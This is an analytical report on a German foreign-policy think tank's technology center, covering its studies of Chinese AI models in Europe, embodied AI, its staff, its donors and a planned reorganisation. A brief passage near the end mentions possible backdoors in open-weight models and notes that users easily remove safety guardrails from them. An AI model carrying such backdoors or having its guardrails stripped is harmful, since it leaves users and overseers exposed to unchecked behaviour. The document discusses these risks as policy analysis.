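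The third study, *China's AI Sweeps into Europe*, covers the models that developers build into their own software. Weber wrote it with Céline Nauer of the Naumann Foundation, which published it. They used data from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to hundreds of models. Krempl (2026) reports in *Forscher* that Chinese models processed 61 percent of the tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) from Germany in July and August 2026, and 58 percent of those from the EU. A year earlier the share had been about 15 percent. Worldwide downloads of Chinese models from the platform Hugging Face had passed 3.6 billion by September, twice the American figure. The study attributes this to low prices, a shrinking performance gap and permissive licences.

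By contrast, Bitkom's press release *KI aus China?* (2026) reports that Chinese AI is practically irrelevant to German business. The digital industry association's survey, from almost the same weeks, covered 603 companies with at least 20 employees. Among those that use AI, 76 percent use ChatGPT, 35 percent Microsoft Copilot and 28 percent Google's Gemini, according to IT Finanzmagazin's *KI-Modelle aus China?* (2026). Only 2 percent use DeepSeek and 1 percent Alibaba's Qwen, and no company mentioned Mistral.

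Both results can be right. OpenRouter attracts developers who compare prices and switch models, while a company that pays for ChatGPT or Copilot never appears in its data. The survey, by contrast, can miss Chinese models, because it asked about AI applications and a manager may not know that a supplier built its product on Qwen. Tokens also overstate the economic weight of cheap models. *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus* (陈 2026), an article on a Chinese state news site, reports that six Chinese models processed 111 trillion of OpenRouter's 210 trillion tokens in a week of November 2026. But in software implementation, the type of task on which customers spent most, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 took 22 percent of the spending and the leading Chinese model about 10 percent. The 61 percent figure therefore describes a fast-growing part of the German market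 and shouldn't be applied to the whole market.

The rise from 15 to 61 percent within a year is also evidence against dependence. If developers can move to Chinese models that quickly, most of them can probably move away. The exceptions would be companies that have adapted a model to their own data, because they would have to repeat that work.

### Hosted apps and models that users run themselves

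Many of these Chinese models are open-weight. EUISS (2025), the EU's institute for security studies, explains that others can use and adapt DeepSeek's R1 model because the company released its trained parameters, though not its complete training data or code. A German company can run such a model on its own servers.

This removes some of the risks that Weber describes for apps. ByteDance can read what people type into Dola, change its answers overnight or withdraw it from a country, but the maker of an open-weight model can't do any of this to a copy on someone else's server. The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European open digital ecosystems* points out that developers cannot recall weights after releasing them. OpenRouter's token counts don't show whether a Chinese model is running on its maker's servers, because American and European companies can host Chinese open models too.

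Other risks stay with the model wherever it runs. If the fault that CrowdStrike found lies in the weights, a server in Frankfurt will produce the same bad code. Lingua Sinica cites research showing that China has extended "public opinion guidance", its method of shaping public narratives, to the way companies create AI. Users can test for such problems but may miss a flaw that appears only under rare conditions. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models* that the EU's cybersecurity agency and the Commission's research centre are now testing these models alongside American and European ones. Such tests are a better guide to the security risk than market shares.

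Weber and Nauer's strongest argument about leverage is that Western countries are open to Chinese models, while China keeps most Western services out. Chinese export restrictions would therefore hurt Western users, but Western restrictions would barely affect China. Officials from China's commerce ministry have discussed export limits on high-performance models, both closed and open, with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, according to The Decoder's *China eyes export curbs on its top AI models*, though any rules might cover only future models.

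Such limits would let European companies keep the versions they already have but deny them new ones. That loss matters in a field that moves this fast, but the companies would have time to find a replacement. Beijing would also hurt its own companies. BOFIT (2026), a research institute of the Bank of Finland, explains that Chinese developers give models away partly to earn money later from cloud and support services.

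### Embodied AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI with the same cognitive abilities as a human. Embodied AI perceives and acts through a body, such as a robot, drone or car, and learns from what happens. One example is a group of factory robots that can build a sports car and then a truck, notice changes on the production line and share what they learn with one another. Chinese researchers also use the term for agents in simulated environments.

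*China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) examines whether China is pursuing a different route to AGI from the large language models on which American companies concentrate. It draws on government plans, statements by leading scientists, a list of research centers and counts of academic papers. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University in Washington published the study in December 2025. Weber, the only author from DGAP, wrote it with three CSET researchers.

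Official support for embodied intelligence has grown. Beijing's city government mentioned it in an AI policy in May 2023. A national guide from October 2024 grades embodied systems in stages, ending with AGI. In February 2025 the city set a goal of deploying about 10,000 embodied robots by 2027 and building an industry worth 100 billion yuan ($13.8 billion). A month later, embodied intelligence appeared in the national government's annual work report for the first time. The number of papers rose from 2023 onward and jumped in the second quarter of 2025.

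Hannas and colleagues show convincingly that China wants to lead in robots. Their evidence for a link to AGI is weaker, because it comes mostly from scientists who work on embodied AI and have reason to promote it. They warn that embodiment will not automatically lead to AGI, and that outsiders cannot easily tell how well skills learned in simulation carry over to real settings. Their argument also relies on the weaknesses of language models, including "limited reasoning ability", a description that no longer fits the best models of late 2026.

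The authors recommend that the United States and its allies monitor Chinese AI systematically, test China's claims and consider approaches to AGI beyond larger language models. In his app study, Weber argues that Europe missed the chatbot era but that its strength in robotics gives it a better starting position in embodied AI. According to a study he co-authored, a single district of Beijing has 297 companies in the field, which suggests how hard it will be for Europe to compete. China also has the world's largest stock of industrial robots, according to MERICS's *Embodied AI*, although its humanoid robots still depend on AI chips and software from the American company Nvidia.

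### Leverage and the American comparison

Suppliers can turn dependence into leverage. Teer (2025) recounts in *Tech War 2.0* how China sharply reduced its exports of critical minerals to most countries in 2025, forcing Washington to retreat on technology controls it had called non-negotiable. But factories use minerals up and must keep buying them, while a downloaded model keeps working. Weber and Laha cite China's hold on rare earths to argue that Beijing would exploit dominance in chips. The comparison fits chips much better than open-weight models, because chips wear out and few countries can make them.

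The clearest case of a cut-off in AI itself comes from the United States. The US government temporarily restricted foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on national security grounds. Anthropic could not check nationalities in real time, so it switched the models off more widely, and companies and researchers who had built their work around them suddenly lost access. The Naumann Foundation's summary of Weber's app study describes this alongside the DeepSeek case and warns about decisions made in Washington as well as Beijing. Weber also mentions the CLOUD Act, and the study recommends partnerships with South Korea and Canada instead of reliance on one supplier.

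This is more even-handed than the center's mission statement, which named only China in connection with strategic dependencies. The center's research as a whole is less balanced. American companies have 80 percent of Europe's cloud market, according to figures from the insurer Allianz reported by Euronews (2026). The US government also has a programme to export American AI technology, from infrastructure to applications, which GPPi's *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026) calls largely overlooked. CERRE's *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* (2026) describes how commitments to buy American AI chips, made to avoid higher tariffs and export controls, shape European AI policy. By the tests that Weber applies to China, American AI is the larger dependency for Europe today. There may be good reasons to fear it less, such as the alliance and independent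 courts, but the studies should state and weigh them.

In 2025 a Malaysian and a Chinese company agreed to buy Lumileds, a Dutch maker of automotive semiconductors, but the United States stopped the sale on security grounds. Weber and Laha's brief uses the case to show the risk of Malaysia's closeness to China. The case is equally good evidence that Washington can block the sale of a Dutch company.

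As a last step, the center's researchers want Europe to make things that others need. In *Das KI-Momentum ergreifen*, a memo that DGAP (2025) published after the German election, Muñoz urged Germany to develop indispensable technologies within the Western range of products from chips to cloud services. According to Wang (2026), in *EU tech sovereignty may be 'illusion' as China, US dominate AI*, a Chinese academic has given Beijing the same advice about countries such as those in the EU. The center's researchers write much less about which European product could become indispensable and how long that would take.

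The EU can also respond with trade policy. Its Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since December 2023, targets governments that restrict or threaten to restrict trade or investment to force a change in European policy. The Commission investigates, the member states decide by qualified majority whether coercion has taken place, and the EU can then impose tariffs or limit access to its services, investment and public contracts. The instrument would be suitable if China withheld chips to punish a European decision. It would be hard to apply to a chatbot with a political slant, or to the American restriction on Claude, which was not an attempt to change European policy.

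In an editorial summarised by Századvég, a Hungarian research institute, *The Economist* accepted that Chinese software carries risks but concluded that "for Europe, the bigger one now is to spurn it". It argued that Europe can no longer count on American technology and that Chinese models are nearly as good. The right response to this argument would be to follow Hagebölling's 2023 advice and ask how much a gain in security is worth. Weber and Laha do not make that assessment for the export policy they propose.

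### Accidents, misuse and loss of control

The studies are almost entirely about which country controls AI. *Marginalizing Europe* does not discuss accidents or loss of control, and its security concerns are coercion and the military use of chips. Hannas and colleagues mention loss of control, accidents and human extinction in one sentence, as other people's predictions. They list safety as one of 15 research areas in a Chinese white paper without saying what the work involves. They include robots that exchange evolving code in real time among the advantages of embodied AI, but do not ask how anyone would stop an error from spreading the same way.

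Weber's app study comes closer to the subject of loss of control. Weber worries about backdoors and deliberately harmful code, which are forms of misuse, and about models that act with some autonomy. But the autonomous models he describes serve the interests of their home country, while researchers who study loss of control worry about systems that serve neither their makers nor anyone else.

Users can also remove the safety guardrails of open-weight models with minimal effort, and thousands of such altered versions already circulate, according to the Centre for Future Generations. A European open-weight model of the same ability would reduce dependence on China but carry the same risk.

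## Staff, money and the reorganisation of 2026

DGAP's annual report, *Jahresbericht 2025/2026* (2026), lists seven people at the center as of 31 May 2026: Claudia Schmucker (head), Michael Laha, Emma Laumann, Filip Medunić, Katja Muñoz, Rachel Tausendfreund and Valentin Weber. Only Weber works mainly on AI. Laha, Muñoz and Laumann cover it as part of other subjects, and the other three work on trade, economic security and the United States. The annual report nevertheless puts AI first among the center's topics, although the mission statement does not mention it.

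Weber came to AI from cybersecurity and has a doctorate in the field from Oxford. According to DGAP's *Dr. Valentin Weber*, he studied information controls as a fellow at Harvard in 2019 and led the Norms in Cyberspace project before he began working on Chinese AI exports. This background may explain why he writes much more about who controls a model than about accidents.

Laha joined in November 2024 to cover China's technology policy. According to DGAP's profile *Michael Laha*, he previously worked at the consultancy Sinolytics, coordinated working groups on China at the Asia Society's Center on US-China Relations, and held a fellowship at MERICS, a China research institute in Berlin. He has a first degree in chemistry and speaks Chinese.

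Muñoz, a political scientist with a doctorate from Hamburg, advised on technology and politics before she came to DGAP. Her fields include influencers, platform regulation and early-warning systems, according to DGAP's *Dr. Katja Muñoz*, and she has recently written about AI in hybrid threats. Laumann is a research assistant who trained in quantitative methods in Amsterdam. She was a data analyst in the AI/Democracy Initiative before joining the center, according to DGAP's *Emma Laumann*.

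None of these four profiles mentions experience in building or testing AI models. The team uses customs records, download counts and newspaper searches, which a social scientist can work with without such experience. For a technical finding, such as DeepSeek's faulty code, Weber cites a security company. This approach is adequate for questions of trade and power, but the center would probably have to rely on others to find out whether an open-weight model contains a backdoor.

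Schmucker is a trade economist. She ran DGAP's programme on globalisation and the world economy from 2002 and has published mostly on the World Trade Organization, the G7 and transatlantic trade, according to DGAP's *Dr. Claudia Schmucker*. Medunić worked on geoeconomics at the European Council on Foreign Relations, and Tausendfreund came from the German Marshall Fund in September 2024 to work on American politics.

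The center also relies more on outsiders than any other part of DGAP, with 11 of the 29 associate fellows in the six research centers: Aya Adachi, Emily Adams, Kai von Carnap, Andreas Goldthau, David Hagebölling, Georgios Kolliarakis, Julian Müller-Kaler, Kim B. Olsen, Manouchehr Shamsrizi, Dominik Tolksdorf and Valbona Zeneli. Hagebölling co-wrote the 2022 report on digital strategy. Some of the others do little work on technology. Olsen studies sanctions and has advised the Danish and German foreign ministries, according to DGAP, and Tolksdorf works on US politics. Tyson Barker, who built the technology programme, is an associate fellow again, but at the center for Eastern Europe.

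Tobias Lindner has the higher rank of senior associate fellow. He was minister of state at the Foreign Office from December 2021 to May 2025 and joined the center in September 2025. He works on transatlantic relations and security policy.

### Changes and conflicting titles

Maria Pericàs Riera, who wrote the 2025 brief on AI influencers with Muñoz, left during the year the annual report covers. Two job titles on other organisations' websites conflict with DGAP's staff list.

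Delphi Forum's speaker page *Claudia Schmucker* lists her as "Co-Head" of DGAP's "Geopolitics, Geoeconomics and Tech Program", although the biography on the page calls her head of the center. The page is undated, but its web address belongs to the seventh Delphi Economic Forum, held in April 2022. Barker was then in charge of technology at DGAP and may have been the other head. If so, DGAP used a joint name for the two programmes before it merged them. Either way, the "Co-Head" title is too old to show a change in 2026, and DGAP's staff list has Schmucker as the only head.

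Weber's status matters more, because he wrote or co-wrote nearly all of the center's recent research on AI. *Valentin Weber*, an undated author page on the website of CEPA, a Washington think tank, lists him as a "senior associate fellow", a title that DGAP gives to outsiders. His DGAP profile, last updated in April 2026, lists him as a senior research fellow, and DGAP's staff list from the end of May includes him among the employees. DGAP's records are the better evidence for the spring. If his status has changed since then, the center no longer has a permanent employee whose main subject is AI.

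### Who pays for DGAP

DGAP took in €8.598 million in 2025, slightly more than the €8.488 million of the year before, and ended the year with a surplus of about €7,000. DGAP breaks the income down as follows:

| Source of income, 2025 | € million | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Project funding | 3.211 | 37% |
| Supporters' association | 2.053 | 24% |
| Core grant from the Foreign Office | 2.033 | 24% |
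| Sales, mainly of the magazine, and sponsorship | 0.690 | 8% |
| Membership fees | 0.416 | 5% |
| Other | 0.194 | 2% |

Companies, foundations and business associations set up the supporters' association (*Fördererkreis*) in 1955 as a separate charity to finance DGAP. Thomas Enders, DGAP's president and a former head of Airbus, also chairs the association.

Public funding exceeds the 24 percent that comes from the core grant, because ministries also pay for projects. The Foreign Office and the development ministry each gave at least €250,000, and the interior ministry and the European Commission each gave between €100,000 and €249,999. The annual report does not give a total for public funding.

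DGAP spent €4.163 million on research in its centers, but its annual report does not list their budgets separately. According to the staff list, the center has 7 of the 45 people in the six research centers. Dividing the spending equally per person would give the center about €650,000, but this is only a rough estimate because salaries and project costs differ.

The center does not seem to have driven DGAP's recent growth. DGAP's project income rose by €239,000 in 2025. The climate and migration centers brought in €488,000 more than in 2024, so project income in the rest of DGAP fell by about €249,000. The accounts don't show whether the technology researchers' project income fell.

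### Technology and defence donors

The annual report has two lists of donors, one for DGAP itself and one for members of the supporters' association. They include these technology and defence companies:

| Company | Gave to DGAP | Gave as a member of the supporters' association |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | €25,000 to €99,999 | |
| Microsoft | up to €9,999 | |
| Google | | up to €20,000 |
| Oracle | up to €9,999 | up to €20,000 |
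| Helsing | | up to €250,000 |
| Northrop Grumman | | up to €250,000 |
| Saab | | up to €100,000 |
| KNDS | | up to €50,000 |
| Thales | | up to €50,000 |
| Airbus Defence and Space | €25,000 to €99,999 | up to €20,000 |
| MBDA | €25,000 to €99,999 | |

The German company Helsing makes AI software and drones for armed forces. SAP and Deutsche Telekom, which have a direct interest in European cloud rules, each gave up to €20,000 through the association. The laser maker Trumpf, which supplies the chip industry and is therefore affected by export controls, gave up to €50,000.

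Meta, Microsoft and Google together gave at most €130,000, or 1.5 percent of DGAP's income. That is unlikely to buy much influence, and Muñoz's calls for strict enforcement of platform rules and for access to platform data run against Meta's interests. The seven defence companies in the table may have given as much as €920,000, close to 11 percent of income, but the lists don't show which work the money paid for. Donors to the association earmarked €932,000 of its contribution for research. DGAP attributes the increase over 2024 mainly to two other units, the Center for Security and Defense and the Karl Kaiser Forum, a strategy group founded in 2025.

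The Foreign Office has a stronger position than any company. It pays the core grant, funds the project on Chinese AI exports, and is one of the main readers of the resulting advice. Staff also move between the two institutions. Lindner joined the center four months after leaving the ministry, and Kaan Sahin moved to the ministry in 2021. None of this is evidence that the ministry changed a finding.

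Funding can more easily affect which subjects get studied. The center's projects on DGAP's website include one on China's AI exports and none on America's, although Europe depends more on American AI. The grant is probably part of the reason, but Weber was already a China specialist, and the German foreign ministry has obvious reasons to want research on China.

DGAP describes itself as independent and non-partisan. Its annual report contains no rules on what donors may influence or on conflicts of interest among its researchers. DGAP set up a foundation in 2010 to preserve its independence in the long term, according to its *Struktur* (2026). The foundation is listed among DGAP's members with a contribution of up to €50,000, at most 0.6 percent of DGAP's income and far too little to make up for the loss of a large donor. DGAP also owns a consulting company, founded in 2011, whose surpluses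 help fund its work. The annual report does not name the company's clients.

DGAP publishes its donors by bracket, so outsiders can see who funds it. They would learn more if DGAP also stated which project each grant supports, as Weber's profile does for the Foreign Office's money.

### The plan for a new technology center

On 6 January 2026, DGAP appointed Kira Vinke, head of its climate center, and Patrick Keller, head of its Center for Security and Defense, as deputy research directors to help the director, Thomas Kleine-Brockhoff, develop the research institute (DGAP 2026). In the same statement, DGAP said that its research centers "remain unchanged in terms of their thematic focus and structure".

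By June the plan had changed, and the annual report announced two new centers for the summer of 2026, one on India and one on technology. In his preface, Enders describes the technology center's subject as the link between technology and geoeconomics, while the chapter on DGAP's plans describes it as combining geopolitics with the development of technology. The existing center already covers all of this. The annual report does not explain what would happen to that center, or name a head or a funder for the new technology center.

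According to another chapter, on DGAP's 70th anniversary, Kleine-Brockhoff set out DGAP's future direction in September 2025 as security and defence, European cohesion, and technology and geoeconomics. The chapter also says that DGAP has reorganised the corresponding centers and that they have started work. This is true of the centers for security and Europe, but it contradicts the plan to open a technology center in the summer.

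The new technology center did not open over the summer. On 31 August, diplo.news reported that the India and technology centers were "currently being established". On 1 December, the programme menu on DGAP's website included an India Center but no new technology center, and it still listed the AI/Democracy Initiative, China's AI Exports and Norms in Cyberspace under the old center. DGAP's list of press releases did not include an announcement of an opening either. A few days later, the center's page still had the old name and did not mention a successor.

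The sources do not establish whether the new center has opened, who leads it or whether it replaces the old one. DGAP's recent practice suggests that it had not opened by early December, because DGAP named the heads of two other centers months before opening them and has announced no head for this one. DGAP announced Keller's appointment in July 2025 and reopened the security center that autumn. It announced Linn Selle as head of the Europe Center in September 2025 and formally launched that center in March 2026.

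The "new" technology center may be the present one with a different name and head. Enders's preface also calls the security and Europe centers "new", although elsewhere the annual report describes the first as reopened and the second as revived. On the other hand, the report refers to founding the technology center and pairs it with the India Center, which had no direct predecessor among the six existing centers. A relaunch seems more likely, mainly because two centers with almost the same subject would make little sense in an institute whose centers have 45 researchers and support staff.

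### New leadership

The decision now rests with Vinke and Keller, who succeeded Kleine-Brockhoff as directors on 1 October 2026. He stepped down on medical advice after two years and remains at DGAP as a senior fellow. According to diplo.news, Kleine-Brockhoff told members that DGAP had gained 40 institutional partners during his time as director, and that he had also reformed its finances and administration.

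Neither successor is a specialist in technology or trade. Vinke worked at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research from 2014 to 2022 and co-chaired the government's advisory board on civilian crisis prevention. Keller headed policy and communications at the German aerospace industry association, wrote speeches for two defence ministers and was vice president of the Federal Academy for Security Policy. Both were expected to keep running their own centers as well.

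They will also have to decide who works on what, because several other parts of DGAP now work on technology too. Keller's researchers study arms cooperation and technology, including how to finance defence innovation. That work is close to the question about civilian and military technology that Barker's programme took up in 2020. The center for Eastern Europe works on digital sovereignty and on authoritarian states' efforts to set norms. The Karl Kaiser Forum is preparing a paper on technological leadership.

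The annual report describes the center in two different ways. A center for technology and geoeconomics would largely be the existing one under a shorter name. A center for geopolitics and technology, however, could exclude Schmucker's trade research and Medunić's work on economic security, and so partly undo the 2023 merger.
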